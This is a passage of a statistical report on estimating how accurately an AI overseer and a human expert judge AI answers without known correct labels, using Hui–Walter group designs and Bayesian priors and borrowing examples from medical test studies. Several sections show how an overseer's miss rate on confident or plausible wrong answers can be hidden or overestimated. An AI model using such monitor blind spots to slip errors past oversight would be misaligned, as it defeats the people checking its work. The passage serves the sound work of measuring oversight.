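| | Overseer: "correct" | Overseer: "incorrect" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: "correct" | 288 | 162 | 450 |
| Expert: "incorrect" | 232 | 318 | 550 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

An analyst who combines Table A with Table C and assumes constant accuracy would calculate as follows:

- The expert's acceptance rate changes by 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30, and the overseer's by 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18. Their product is 0.054.
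- The covariance is 0.06 in Table A and 0.288 − 0.45 × 0.52 = 0.054 in Table C.
- D = √((0.054 + 0.054 − 0.06)² + 4 × 0.06 × 0.054) = 0.1235.
- The expert's J is 0.1235 / 0.18 = 0.686, the overseer's is 0.1235 / 0.30 = 0.412, and the gap is 0.054 / 0.1235 = 0.437.

The covariance in Table A then gives base rates of 0.69 and 0.26, instead of the true 0.80 and 0.40. The expert appears to accept incorrect answers at a rate of 0.75 − 0.686 × 0.694 = 0.27, and the overseer at a rate of 0.70 − 0.412 × 0.694 = 0.41.

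| | True in Table A's group | True in Table C's group | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's sensitivity / specificity | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.96 / 0.73 |
| Overseer's sensitivity / specificity | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.60 | 0.83 / 0.59 |

The expert's estimated specificity is wrong by 0.12, although only the overseer's accuracy differs between the groups. The overseer's estimated sensitivity is higher than its true value in both groups, and its estimated specificity is slightly lower than in both, so neither estimate is an average of the two groups' values. All the estimates are plausible and reproduce all eight counts exactly, so the analyst has no sign that they are wrong.

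The estimated ratio of the raters' J values is also wrong here, although it stays correct when the raters share errors. The changes in acceptance rates give a ratio of 0.30 / 0.18 = 1.67, but the true ratio is 1.5 in the first group and 2.5 in the second.

*Diagnosing diagnostic tests* simulates the case where only one test's sensitivity differs between populations. The estimated sensitivity can be biased towards its value in the population with more disease, because that population supplies most of the data on sick individuals. Similarly, in the invented tables, if the overseer's sensitivity falls to 0.70 in the second group but its specificity stays at 0.70, the estimated sensitivity is 0.82, close to the first group's 0.80. The overseer's estimated specificity is exactly right, but the expert's is 0.75 instead of 0.85.

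### Difficulty levels

Splitting questions into easy and hard is the most obvious way to get a large gap, since AI systems make more mistakes on hard questions. Many benchmarks already record difficulty levels or have an easier counterpart on the same subject.

But people also make more mistakes on hard questions. Suppose the expert's sensitivity and specificity both fall by 0.10 in the second group, to 0.80 and 0.75, and the overseer's fall to 0.70 and 0.60 as before. The method then estimates a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.65 for the expert, and 0.85 and 0.56 for the overseer. Both specificity estimates are lower than the true values in either group. An analyst might conclude that the expert accepts 35% of wrong answers, when the true rates are 15% on easy questions and 25% on hard ones.

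Medical tests also work better on obvious cases. In the malaria study by Gonçalves and colleagues, people who tested positive on both the rapid test and a DNA test were very probably infected. Among them, microscopy found the parasite in 98 of 100 people aged five or over with a fever, but in only 20 of 44 children under five without one. Fever is a sensible way to group patients, but here the infections in patients with a fever were also easier to find with a microscope.

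Adding groups of intermediate difficulty gives more data to test the model, but it may not solve the problem. Suppose there are only two kinds of item, easy and hard, and the groups mix them in different proportions. Each group's table is then a weighted average of the table for easy items and the table for hard ones, so the groups lie on a straight line when we plot their three shares. Groups judged with constant accuracy also lie on a straight line, as the previous section described. The model would therefore fit ten of these mixed groups perfectly and still give the expert 0.98 and 0.65, because it treats the line between hard and easy items as the line between incorrect and correct answers.

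Difficulty levels are safe to use as groups only if difficulty affects the AI and not the raters. This might be true of long calculations, where an AI sometimes makes mistakes but a person with a calculator can check each step. It is unlikely for questions that are hard because the subject is obscure. Given how badly the estimates can go wrong, difficulty levels seem a poor default.

### Domains

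Dividing items by subject has some practical advantages. Most datasets already record the subject, and nobody has to judge how hard a question is. An AI's weakness in a subject can also have little to do with how hard its answers are to check. For instance, the AI may have seen few examples of a particular file format or legal system, while a person with the right reference book can easily check its answers.

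The main objection is that each domain usually has a different expert, such as a chemist for the chemistry answers and a historian for the history answers. The method works with different people only if the chemists as a group have the same sensitivity and specificity as the historians. There is little evidence on whether they do. Phan and colleagues found that rates of dispute over the Humanity's Last Exam answer key were similar in biology, chemistry and health to those in the whole benchmark, but these rates don't separate sensitivity from specificity.

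The overseer's accuracy is likely to vary more. A non-expert with a background in biology will catch more mistakes in biology than in law, and a language model acting as overseer has its own strong and weak subjects. If its weak subjects are also those where the AI under test makes the most mistakes, the data will look like Tables A and C. This overlap is quite likely when the overseer and the AI under test are related models. The Senegal study has a similar problem, because a different species of parasite dominates in each of its two areas and the urine test detected one species much better than the other.

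Domains can also be too small or too alike. GPQA's main set covers three subjects, with about 150 questions each on average. Even if an overseer's acceptance rate differed by 0.20 between two of them, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.055. A strong AI may also be right about equally often in all three. It is better to choose the domains in advance, based on what is known about the AI's weaknesses and on who will judge the answers, because an analyst who tries all pairs and reports the one that gives sensible results is selecting on noise.

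### A model's confidence

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, group items by a model's score. They study calibration, or whether a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right, when the only available labels contain errors. Their method for two raters chooses a score threshold, splits the items into two groups at that threshold, and solves the Hui–Walter equations to find each rater's error rates. For oversight, the score could be the AI's confidence in its own answer or a second model's estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct.

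The score doesn't need to be calibrated. A model that says 90% when it is right 60% of the time is good enough, as long as its high-scoring answers are correct more often than its low-scoring ones. Hanada and Futami also work out how close the equations are to having no unique solution. They measure this by a determinant, which shows how strongly the six observed shares respond to changes in the six unknowns:

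determinant = J(expert)² × J(overseer)² × gap².

For Tables A and B this is 0.75² × 0.50² × 0.40² = 0.0225. If the gap were 0.10, it would be 0.0014, one-sixteenth as large. Weak raters shrink the determinant just as similar groups do. If an overseer's J is half as large, the gap must be twice as wide to keep the determinant the same.

Researchers can easily produce a confidence score for every item. They can also form the groups after the raters have finished. Gonçalves and colleagues defend this practice for medical studies, where a doctor may learn that a patient has a fever only after recruiting them. The confidence threshold should still be independent of the data used for the estimates, so Hanada and Futami fix it in advance or choose it on a separate sample. Researchers also must not use the expert labels or overseer verdicts to form groups. For example, putting all items that the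 expert accepted in one group would give the expert a sensitivity of one and a specificity of zero in that group.

The method assumes that a rater's error rate doesn't vary with the score among items with the same true label. For wrong answers, the overseer would have to catch confident mistakes as often as hesitant ones. That seems doubtful, because a model is often confidently wrong when it repeats a common misconception that the overseer may share. Confident answers may also be better written, and the AI's wording may reveal its confidence to the overseer.

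Suppose the base rate of correct answers is 0.80 in the high-confidence group and 0.40 in the low-confidence group. The expert has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 in both. The overseer accepts 80% of correct answers in both groups, but it rejects only 55% of wrong answers in the high-confidence group, compared with 70% in the low-confidence group. The acceptance rates then differ between groups by 0.30 for the expert and 0.23 for the overseer, and the covariance between their labels is 0.042 in the high-confidence group and 0.09 in the low-confidence group. From these values, the two-group formula estimates the overseer's specificity at 0.73, which is higher than its true value in either group.

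This happens because the method extrapolates from the difference between the two groups. The overseer accepts fewer answers in the low-confidence group than in the high-confidence one, partly because fewer are correct and partly because the wrong ones are easier to spot. The method assumes the whole drop comes from the lower base rate of correct answers, and extends the trend to a hypothetical group in which every answer is wrong. It therefore overestimates how often the overseer rejects wrong answers. This is a harmful error in a safety evaluation, since the overseer is worst at catching the mistakes that look most trustworthy.

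Hanada and Futami's experiments don't settle whether the assumption holds for real raters. Their two-rater experiments used four tabular datasets on subjects such as income and credit default, and simulated the raters by flipping the original labels at fixed rates, so the raters' accuracy was constant by construction. The typical error in the estimated error rates was 0.026 with two groups and 0.017 with up to ten, though the fitting methods also differed. Their test with real human labels had three people classify each image, so it didn't need groups to identify the raters' accuracy.

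A score from a model unrelated to both the AI and the overseer would be safer than the AI's own confidence. It would still partly measure how hard an item is, so the objections to difficulty levels apply to it too.

### The same questions answered by two AIs

Forming the groups from stronger and weaker AI systems, as in Tables A and B, gives the evaluator more control than any other way of forming them. If the systems answer the same questions, the subjects and the experts are the same in both groups. The evaluator can also choose the gap in accuracy. If a strong system is right 80% of the time, there is usually an older or smaller one that is right 40% of the time.

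However, even when two systems answer the same questions, one system's correct answers can be harder to judge than the other's. Suppose half of 1,000 questions are easy and half are hard. The stronger system gets 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones right, and the weaker system gets 70% and 10% right. Easy questions then account for 59% of the stronger system's correct answers but 88% of the weaker system's. If the overseer accepts 88% of correct answers to easy questions and 68% of correct answers to hard ones, whichever system gave them, its sensitivity is 0.80 for the stronger system and 0.86 for the weaker one.

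Wrong answers are probably a bigger problem. A weak system may make obvious mistakes, such as giving a sum that doesn't add up or answering a different question, while a strong system's mistakes are more likely to come with a plausible argument. The overseer's specificity would then be lower for the stronger system, as it was for confident answers in the earlier example, and the method would again overestimate it.

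Vaccination creates a similar problem for tests of bovine tuberculosis. Rydevik, Innocent and McKendrick (2018), in *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, planned a trial of a test meant to distinguish infected cattle from vaccinated ones. Vaccinated animals should have less tuberculosis, so they could serve as the group with the lower base rate. But a vaccine can affect how an animal reacts to the test, so the researchers did not want to assume the test was equally accurate in both groups.

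They proposed four groups: vaccinated and unvaccinated animals in an area with a lot of tuberculosis, and vaccinated and unvaccinated animals in an area with little. Each of the two tests has one sensitivity and specificity for vaccinated animals and another for unvaccinated ones. That makes 12 unknowns (eight accuracy figures and four base rates), and the four tables supply 12 numbers. In effect, this is two Hui–Walter designs, one for vaccinated animals and one for unvaccinated ones, each with the two areas as its groups.

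An oversight study could do the same with two AI systems and two domains. The raters' accuracy could then differ between the systems, but for each system it would have to be the same in both domains. If the analyst also assumes that the expert is equally accurate for both systems, there are only ten unknowns, and the two spare numbers provide a partial check. However, the estimates then depend entirely on the gap between domains, which may be much smaller than the gap between systems. Rydevik and colleagues simulated studies with 10,000 to 100,000 animals and concluded that the samples had to be very large, partly because they wanted to show that a test gives fewer than 15 false positives per 10,000 healthy animals. That standard is far stricter than an overseer needs.

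Evaluators can avoid some differences between two AI systems by removing the systems' names and putting their answers into the same format. Raters who know an answer comes from the weaker system may become more suspicious, which would raise their specificity and lower their sensitivity. In the malaria study, technicians who read the microscope slides didn't know a patient's age or whether they had a fever, but those who read the rapid tests did. A smaller version of the stronger system's model, or the same model with less time to reason, may also write more like the stronger system than an unrelated model would.

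A rater shouldn't judge both answers to the same question, because comparing them may reveal a mistake that neither would reveal alone. The evaluator can divide the answers so that each rater sees only one per question. The two groups of answers are still not independent samples, because they share the same questions, so the evaluator should compute standard errors by resampling whole questions, each with both its answers.

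With these precautions, two AI systems answering the same questions seem the best of the four options, mainly because the gap between them can be large. Constant specificity is still the least convincing assumption. Mixing in a small set of very carefully checked wrong answers from both systems would test it better than further argument.

### What three or more groups can check

Two groups leave no spare numbers, but more groups do. G groups supply 3G numbers for four accuracy figures and G base rates, so the number of surplus counts is

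3G − (4 + G) = 2G − 4.

Hanada and Futami derive the same count. With three groups, we can use the two spare numbers to check whether the third table lies on the straight line through the other two. A standard goodness-of-fit test compares that table's distance from the line with the distance sampling error would produce.

Suppose the third group has a base rate of 0.60, halfway between the groups in Tables A and C, and the overseer's sensitivity and specificity are also halfway, at 0.75 and 0.65. The expert then accepts 60% of the items, the overseer accepts 59%, and both accept 42.6%. At the point on the line where the expert accepts 60%, the overseer accepts 61% and both accept 43.65%. These differences are so small that, with 1,000 items per group, a test at the usual 5% level would reject the model only about one time in seven, even though the model's estimate of the expert's specificity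 is about 0.73 instead of the true 0.85.

The test is more likely to detect a change in the overseer's accuracy if the change is abrupt. If the overseer keeps its original 0.80 and 0.70 in the third group, so that only the weaker system's answers cause a problem, the test would reject the model about half the time. A gradual change bends the line only slightly, so it is hard to detect, and groups that mix easy and hard items in different proportions don't bend the line at all.

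A poor fit is therefore good evidence that accuracy varies, or that the raters share errors more in some groups than in others. A good fit is much weaker evidence against either problem, especially with a few hundred items per group, and it can't rule out errors that the raters share equally in every group.

An analyst who doubts that the overseer's accuracy is constant might let it differ in every group and assume only that the expert's is constant. The model then has two unknowns for the expert, 2G for the overseer and G base rates, or 3G + 2 in total, but the groups supply only 3G numbers. Each new group adds three numbers and three unknowns, so adding groups doesn't remove the shortfall of two.

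The two missing numbers can be the expert's sensitivity and specificity. As with Table A, an analyst who knew that these were 0.90 and 0.85 would need only Table C, provided the errors are independent. The expert's acceptance rate of 0.45 equals 0.15 + 0.75 × base rate, so the base rate is 0.40. Dividing the covariance, 0.054, by 0.75 × 0.40 × 0.60 gives the overseer's J, 0.30. The overseer accepts incorrect answers at a rate of 0.52 − 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.40, so its specificity is 0.60 and its sensitivity is 0.70, the values used to make the table. In practice nobody knows the expert's accuracy exactly, but an analyst can express a rough estimate of it as a prior.

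## How does a Bayesian model use prior knowledge of expert accuracy?

An analyst can use a rough idea of how accurate the experts are, such as "right about nine times in ten", as a prior in a Bayesian model. The model combines the prior with the observed counts to produce a posterior, which is a probability distribution for each unknown.

Joseph and colleagues describe a model of this kind for one or two imperfect medical tests in a single group of people. They point out that the older practice of fixing some quantities in advance is a special case of it, since a fixed value is a prior with all its probability on one number.

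### The model

The base rate is π, the expert's sensitivity and specificity are sE and cE, and the overseer's are sO and cO. If errors are independent, the cells of Table A have the following probabilities.

| Cell | Probability | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | π × sE × sO + (1 − π) × (1 − cE) × (1 − cO) | 585 |
| Expert only | π × sE × (1 − sO) + (1 − π) × (1 − cE) × cO | 165 |
| Overseer only | π × (1 − sE) × sO + (1 − π) × cE × (1 − cO) | 115 |
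| Both reject | π × (1 − sE) × (1 − sO) + (1 − π) × cE × cO | 135 |

The likelihood is the probability of getting the observed table, given particular values of the five unknowns. Apart from a constant, it is the product of the four cell probabilities, each raised to the power of its count. Then

posterior ∝ likelihood × prior(π) × prior(sE) × prior(cE) × prior(sO) × prior(cO),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". All the accounts of Table A with independent errors reproduce the counts exactly, so they have the same likelihood. Only the priors can make one of them more probable than another.

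The priors are usually beta distributions, which cover the range from zero to one. The density of Beta(a, b) at x is proportional to x^(a − 1) × (1 − x)^(b − 1), and its mean is a / (a + b). Joseph and colleagues suggest thinking of a Beta(a, b) prior as an earlier sample of a + b cases, a of them positive. For an expert's sensitivity, the sample would be a + b correct answers, of which the expert accepted a. If the analyst knew which answers were correct, they could update the prior by adding the number of correct answers the expert accepted to a and the number the expert rejected to b. For example, if the expert accepted 90 of 100 correct answers, a Beta(31.5, 3.5) prior would become a Beta(121.5, 13.5) posterior.

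### From a belief to a prior

Suppose the analyst believes that the expert accepts about 90% of correct answers, give or take 5 points. If the 5 points are a standard deviation, then

a + b = mean × (1 − mean) / SD² − 1 = 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05² − 1 = 35.

Ninety percent of 35 is 31.5, so the prior is Beta(31.5, 3.5). It puts 95% of its probability between about 0.78 and 0.97.

The same words could also mean that the analyst is 95% sure the value lies between 0.85 and 0.95, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.025. That makes a + b equal to 143, about four times as much imaginary evidence. So it is better to ask people for a range and how sure they are of it. Joseph and colleagues asked a panel of specialists in tropical medicine for 95% ranges, then used the middle of each range as the mean and a quarter of its width as the standard deviation. For example, the panel thought that stool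 examination detects between 5% and 45% of infections, which gives a mean of 0.25, a standard deviation of 0.10 and a prior of Beta(4.44, 13.31).

The size of the imaginary sample also helps an analyst check whether a prior is too strong. A prior equivalent to 143 cases is too strong for an analyst who would change their mind after seeing ten checked answers. Lewis and Torgerson use Beta(9, 1) for a test they expect to have a specificity of about 90%. This prior has the same mean as Beta(31.5, 3.5) but is equivalent to only ten cases, and its 95% range runs from 66.4% to 99.7%.

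Most models give sensitivity and specificity independent priors. *Bayesian Sample Size Determination for Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Studies* (Dendukuri, Rahme and colleagues, 2004) defends this for a laboratory test with a fixed cutoff. Human experts have no such cutoff. A stricter expert rejects more of both good and bad answers, which lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. If the analyst is mainly unsure how strict the expert is, a prior in which one rate tends to fall as the other rises would be more realistic.

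### The parasite survey

Joseph and colleagues applied the model to their survey of 162 Cambodian refugees. Both tests were positive for 38 people, only the blood test for 87, only the stool examination for two, and neither for 35. The specialists expected stool examination to miss many infections but rarely give a false positive, because it requires seeing the parasite under a microscope. The blood test can react to other parasites or to an infection that has been cured, so they were much less sure of its specificity. The 95% ranges they gave were:

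| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Stool examination | 5–45% | 90–100% |
| Blood test | 65–95% | 35–100% |

The share of people infected had a uniform prior, which treats every value from zero to one as equally likely. The next table gives the median for each quantity, with its 95% credible interval in brackets. If the model and priors are right, this interval contains the true value with 95% probability.

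| | Prior | Stool examination alone | Blood test alone | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share infected | 0.50 (0.03–0.98) | 0.74 (0.41–0.98) | 0.80 (0.23–0.99) | 0.76 (0.52–0.91) |
| Stool sensitivity | 0.24 (0.07–0.47) | 0.30 (0.21–0.47) | – | 0.31 (0.22–0.44) |
| Stool specificity | 0.95 (0.89–0.99) | 0.95 (0.88–0.99) | – | 0.96 (0.91–0.99) |
| Blood test sensitivity | 0.81 (0.63–0.92) | – | 0.83 (0.73–0.92) | 0.89 (0.80–0.95) |
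| Blood test specificity | 0.72 (0.31–0.96) | – | 0.58 (0.22–0.94) | 0.67 (0.36–0.95) |

The model estimates that the true infection rate is close to the blood test's raw figure of 77.2%, because it attributes most of the gap between the two tests to infections that the stool examination missed.

The first and last columns show that the analysts learned a lot from the survey about the share infected, something about both sensitivities, and almost nothing about the specificities. Only about 39 people were uninfected, while the prior for stool specificity alone carried as much weight as data on 75 such people. Tests of oversight on a strong AI system have the same problem. Most of the system's answers are correct, so there are few incorrect ones from which to estimate a rater's specificity, and the posterior may be little more than the prior.

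### Fitting the model step by step

This posterior has no simple formula, so Joseph and colleagues used a Gibbs sampler, an algorithm that draws random values for some of the unknowns while holding the others fixed, then switches. It works here because we can easily estimate which answers are correct if we know the accuracies and base rate, and we can easily count how often each rater was right if we know the correct answers.

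For Table A, let the expert's sensitivity have the Beta(31.5, 3.5) prior and let the expert's specificity have a Beta(42.5, 7.5) prior, which puts specificity at about 85%, give or take 5 points. The base rate and the overseer's sensitivity and specificity have uniform priors. The sampler can start anywhere, but the numbers are easiest to follow if it starts from the account in which both raters err: a base rate of 0.80, an expert with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.85, and an overseer with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.70.

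1. Split each cell into truly correct and truly incorrect answers. Both raters accept a correct answer on 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 57.6% of items and an incorrect one on 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.9%, so an answer they both accept is correct with probability 0.576 / 0.585 = 0.98. The probability is 0.87 if only the expert accepts, 0.56 if only the overseer does, and 0.12 if both reject. The sampler then draws the number of correct answers in each cell at random from these probabilities. It might draw 577, 147, 60 and 18, which makes 802 correct answers and 198 incorrect ones.
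2. Redraw the base rate. A uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), so the new distribution is Beta(803, 199). Suppose the draw is 0.81.
3. Redraw the expert's rates. In this split, the expert accepted 577 + 147 = 724 of the correct answers and rejected 172 of the incorrect ones. Adding the prior gives Beta(755.5, 81.5) for sensitivity and Beta(214.5, 33.5) for specificity. The draws might be 0.91 and 0.86.
4. Redraw the overseer's rates in the same way. The overseer accepted 637 of the correct answers and rejected 135 of the incorrect ones, which gives Beta(638, 166) and Beta(136, 64). The draws might be 0.79 and 0.66.
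5. Go back to the first step with the new values. The four probabilities are now 0.98, 0.90, 0.51 and 0.12.

After many cycles, the share of draws in any range approaches the posterior probability of that range. *Bayesian Estimation of Performance Measures of Cervical Cancer Screening Tests* gives the formula in the first step for any number of tests, so adding a rater changes the procedure little.

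Joseph and colleagues ran 20,500 cycles, discarded the first 500, and repeated the analysis from several starting points to check that the results agreed. Table A also needs a long run because the sampler moves in small steps. Each new draw of the expert's sensitivity typically lands within about 0.01 of the value implied by the latest split, and that split depends on the previous draw. The range of plausible values is more than ten times as wide as these steps.

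### Why at least two quantities need informative priors

With the priors above and unlimited items in the same proportions as Table A, the overseer's specificity would have a posterior median of 0.69 and a 95% interval from 0.57 to 0.97. The interval for sensitivity would be much narrower, from 0.79 to 0.82. With only 1,000 items, sampling error widens both intervals.

A short calculation explains the difference. An expert with a sensitivity of 0.90 rejects one correct answer for every nine accepted, so the correct answers cancel out if we subtract a ninth of the counts for answers the expert labeled "correct" from the counts for those labeled "incorrect". That leaves 250 − 750 / 9 = 167 answers, of which the overseer accepted 115 − 585 / 9 = 50, or 30%. The subtraction also removes a few incorrect answers, but if the expert's and overseer's errors are independent, the overseer accepts the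 same share of those, so the overseer's specificity is 0.70.

This calculation doesn't use the expert's specificity. By the same reasoning, the overseer's sensitivity depends on the expert's specificity but not on the expert's sensitivity. An analyst who knew only that the expert's sensitivity was exactly 0.90 could conclude that the overseer's specificity is 0.70, but the overseer's sensitivity could still be anywhere from 0.78 to 1, and the base rate anywhere from 0.57 to 0.83. Table A has two too few numbers to determine all the unknowns, so the model needs informative priors on at least two quantities.

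More items can't make up for a vague prior. Dendukuri, Rahme and colleagues show that unlimited data mainly rules out the combinations of values that can't produce the observed shares. The prior still determines which of the remaining combinations are more probable. In Table A, the expert's sensitivity can't be below 0.836, because the subtraction would then leave a negative number of accepted answers. This removes the lower end of the Beta(31.5, 3.5) prior, but the prior's shape above 0.836 still largely determines the interval for the overseer's specificity.

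*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* gives the sampling steps for two tests with uniform priors on all parameters. Uniform priors simplify the formulas, but with two raters and one group they make every solution and its mirror solution equally probable, so the posterior mean of the base rate is exactly 0.5 regardless of the data. A sampler that starts near one of the two solutions may stay there and give a false impression of certainty. Informative priors that put the expert's accuracy well above chance remove this problem.

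### One expert label and no overseer verdict

If only the expert has judged the answers, the data consist of a single number, the acceptance rate. Dendukuri and colleagues (2010) note that at least two quantities still need informative priors. With the same two priors and 750 of 1,000 answers accepted, the 95% interval for the base rate is roughly 0.7 to 0.95. The analyst learns almost nothing new about the expert and nothing about an overseer.

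An analyst who assumes a single value for the expert's accuracy, rather than giving it a prior, will get a much narrower interval without good reason. Joseph and colleagues calculated that if the blood test had a sensitivity of exactly 80% and a specificity of exactly 70%, the 95% interval for the infection rate would run from 78% to 99%. With priors instead of these fixed values, it runs from 23% to 99%.

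A disputed COVID-19 survey had a similar problem. Of 3,330 people tested for antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, 50 (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for differences between the sample and the population, the original researchers estimated that between 2.5% and 4.2% of the county had been infected. In earlier trials, the test had been correct for 399 of 401 people without antibodies and 103 of 122 people with them. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, included these counts in their model, without the population adjustment, and got an interval from 0% to 1.8%. The interval includes 0% because the trials couldn't rule out a false positive rate of about 1.5%, which would explain all the positive results.

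The equivalent in oversight is an AI system that is nearly always right. If it answers 98% of questions correctly and the expert has a sensitivity of 0.95, the expert wrongly rejects almost 5% of all answers, although only 2% are incorrect. Any estimate of this system's error rate depends mainly on the prior for the expert's sensitivity.

### Where a belief about experts can come from

Lewis and Torgerson insist that an informative prior needs a solid justification, because it can strongly influence the results. They also stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population tested. In *True versus Apparent Malaria Infection Prevalence*, for example, microscopy and an antibody test were both less sensitive and less specific in Vietnam than in Peru and Cambodia. Similarly, an expert's accuracy on one set of items may not carry over to another.

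The best evidence of expert accuracy comes from items with proven answers, such as theorems with machine-checked proofs or calculations that a program can verify. Mixing some of these into the experts' ordinary work gives separate counts for correct and incorrect answers, and so separate priors for sensitivity and specificity. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) sets the prior for a test's sensitivity to Beta(true positives, false negatives), using counts from a study where the truth was known. This prior is invalid if the study found no false negatives, because the second number must be above zero. Gelman and Carpenter's uniform starting prior avoids this by adding one to each count. A bigger problem is that provable answers are often easier to check than others. Planted errors may also be more obvious than an AI's own errors, and experts may take more care if they suspect a test. All three would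 make the experts look better than they are on ordinary items. If the analyst believes the expert's sensitivity is 0.95 when it is really 0.90, the overseer in Table A appears to have a specificity of 0.60 instead of 0.70.

Audits of answer keys cover more realistic questions, but the items may not be typical. For example, experts disputed 15.4% of the keys in Humanity's Last Exam, partly because of how its organisers selected the questions. If experts dispute 31 of 200 audited keys, using the counts directly gives a Beta(169, 31) prior, with a standard deviation of 0.025. That is too small if the new items differ from the audited ones. Dividing both counts by four keeps the mean and doubles the standard deviation. The choice of divisor is a judgement, as is the decision to use the full counts. Dividing the counts also can't correct a mean that is wrong because the audited items were easier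 or the experts were different people.

Validators' scores, like those from GPQA, need converting to sensitivity and specificity because the validators answered questions instead of judging answers. One way is to assume that an expert solves the question first and accepts the AI's answer only if it matches. The arithmetic is then the same as for a wrong answer key. With four options and an expert who is right 74% of the time, the sensitivity is 0.74 and the specificity is 1 − 0.26 / 3 = 0.91. But experts who read the AI's reasoning may recognise a right answer they couldn't have found, or be persuaded by a wrong one. The conversion clearly fails in Table A, because an expert with a sensitivity of 0.74 would be unlikely to accept 75% of the answers even if every answer were correct.

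The easiest way to check expert accuracy is to have experts relabel their own items some weeks later. If mistakes are random slips with probability e, the two labels differ on a share 2e(1 − e) of the items, so a 10% difference means an error rate of about 5%. But an expert with a firm misconception will give the same wrong label twice, and an expert who remembers the first label is more likely to repeat it. Relabelling therefore gives a minimum error rate, and the prior should be centred above it.

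Some AI evaluation studies base their prior on a general belief about annotators instead of measurements. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) model people and language models who compare two AI responses and choose either one or a tie. They assume that annotators who have passed training or screening are usually right. Their prior gives a weight of 1 to the right choice and 0.05 to each of the two wrong ones, so its mean accuracy is 91%, but it counts for only about as much as one item of data. Such a prior can work when several raters judge many items, because the data soon outweigh it, but it would be far too weak for one expert and one overseer. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) also treat human judgements of AI answers as fallible, and estimate a sensitivity and specificity for each human or automated judge.

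### Letting accuracy vary between domains

A hierarchical prior allows accuracy to differ between domains while still using data from one domain to inform estimates for the others. It assumes that the domain accuracies are scattered around a common centre, and that the amount of scatter is itself uncertain. A single prior for all experts would assume that chemists and historians are equally accurate, while a separate prior for each domain would prevent data about chemists from affecting the estimate for historians.

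Gelman and Carpenter do this with log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which turn a probability p into a number that can take any value. For expert sensitivity, the model would be

log odds of sensitivity in domain d ~ normal(μ, σ),

where μ is the centre and σ the scatter. If σ is zero, the experts are equally accurate in every domain, as the Hui–Walter design requires. If the centre is a sensitivity of 0.90 and σ is 0.3, about two-thirds of domains lie between 0.87 and 0.92. With a σ of 1, they lie between 0.77 and 0.96.

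The model then weighs each domain's own evidence against the common centre. Suppose the centre is 0.90 and σ is 0.3, and the historians accept only seven of ten answers that have been proven correct. Their estimated sensitivity falls to about 0.88, a small drop because ten items are weak evidence. If they accepted 70 of 100, the estimate would fall to about 0.79.

The amount of scatter, σ, is hard to estimate. For the Santa Clara survey, Gelman and Carpenter had 13 earlier studies of the test's specificity but only three of its sensitivity. With a weak prior on σ, the upper limit for the infection rate was 16%, because the model allowed the test's sensitivity in this survey to be as low as 6.5%. They considered that unrealistic and chose a stronger prior, under which sensitivity would typically range from about 0.78 to 0.87 across studies. This lowered the upper limit to 2.1%. Their reasoning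 is sensible, but they tightened the prior after seeing an implausible result. An evaluator with a stake in the outcome should set the prior on σ before seeing the overseer's verdicts. Gelman and Vehtari (2022), in *Building up to a hierarchical model*, provide code for building the model in stages.

Those earlier studies at least tested people whose antibody status was known. Ordinary expert labels come without a known correct answer, so adding domains gives little information about σ unless some domains include items with proven answers. The basic model also assumes that a domain's departure from the centre is independent of its base rate. If experts are less accurate in domains where the AI makes more mistakes, the analyst has to model that link, for example by letting μ fall as the questions get harder.

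## How far do the conclusions depend on the prior?

In Table A, changing the expert's assumed accuracy by a few points barely affects the estimate of the overseer's sensitivity, but it can change the estimate of the overseer's specificity by 30 points. Collecting more items of the same kind doesn't reduce this effect.

### What unlimited data leave undecided

Gustafson explains why by describing the unknowns in a different way. The model of Table A has five unknowns: the base rate and two accuracy figures for each rater. We can describe the same situation with the shares of items in the table's cells, which are three free numbers, plus two of the original unknowns, such as the expert's sensitivity and specificity. The probability of the observed counts depends only on the cell shares, so the posterior splits into two factors:

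posterior(cell shares, expert's accuracy) = posterior(cell shares) × prior(expert's accuracy, given the cell shares).

As items accumulate, the posterior for the shares narrows to their true values. The prior for the expert's accuracy given the shares does not change with the data. Even with unlimited items, the posterior for the expert's accuracy is therefore the analyst's prior for it, given the true shares.

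If two accounts fit the table equally well, an analyst who thought one was twice as probable as the other before seeing any labels should still think so after seeing labels for a million items.

However, a given set of shares rules out some expert accuracies, so the data can narrow the range for the expert without measuring the expert directly. Gustafson calls this "indirect learning". With independent errors, the expert's sensitivity in Table A must therefore be at least 0.836, the share of the overseer's accepted answers that the expert also accepts. A better overseer raises this minimum. In the earlier ranking example, the expert also accepts 618 of the 720 answers that the second overseer accepts, so the expert's sensitivity must be at least 0.858. This minimum holds even if the two overseers share errors.

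### Table A with three different experts

Suppose that three analysts look at Table A and each assumes a different accuracy for the expert.

| Assumed expert sensitivity / specificity | Implied base rate | Implied overseer sensitivity / specificity | Incorrect answers | Of these, accepted by the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.60 | 235 | 94 |
| 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.70 | 200 | 60 |
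| 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 / 0.90 | 154 | 15 |

The estimated sensitivity stays within two points, while the specificity ranges from mediocre to very good, because Table A contains few incorrect answers. In the first row, the overseer accepted 606 of 765 correct answers and 94 of 235 incorrect ones. The second row reclassifies 35 of the incorrect answers as correct, and the overseer had accepted about 34 of them. This hardly changes the overseer's sensitivity, but it reduces the share of incorrect answers it accepted from 40% to 30%. The next step reclassifies another 46 answers, of which the overseer accepted about 45, and that share falls to 10%.

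We can also write the two results as formulas. For Table A,

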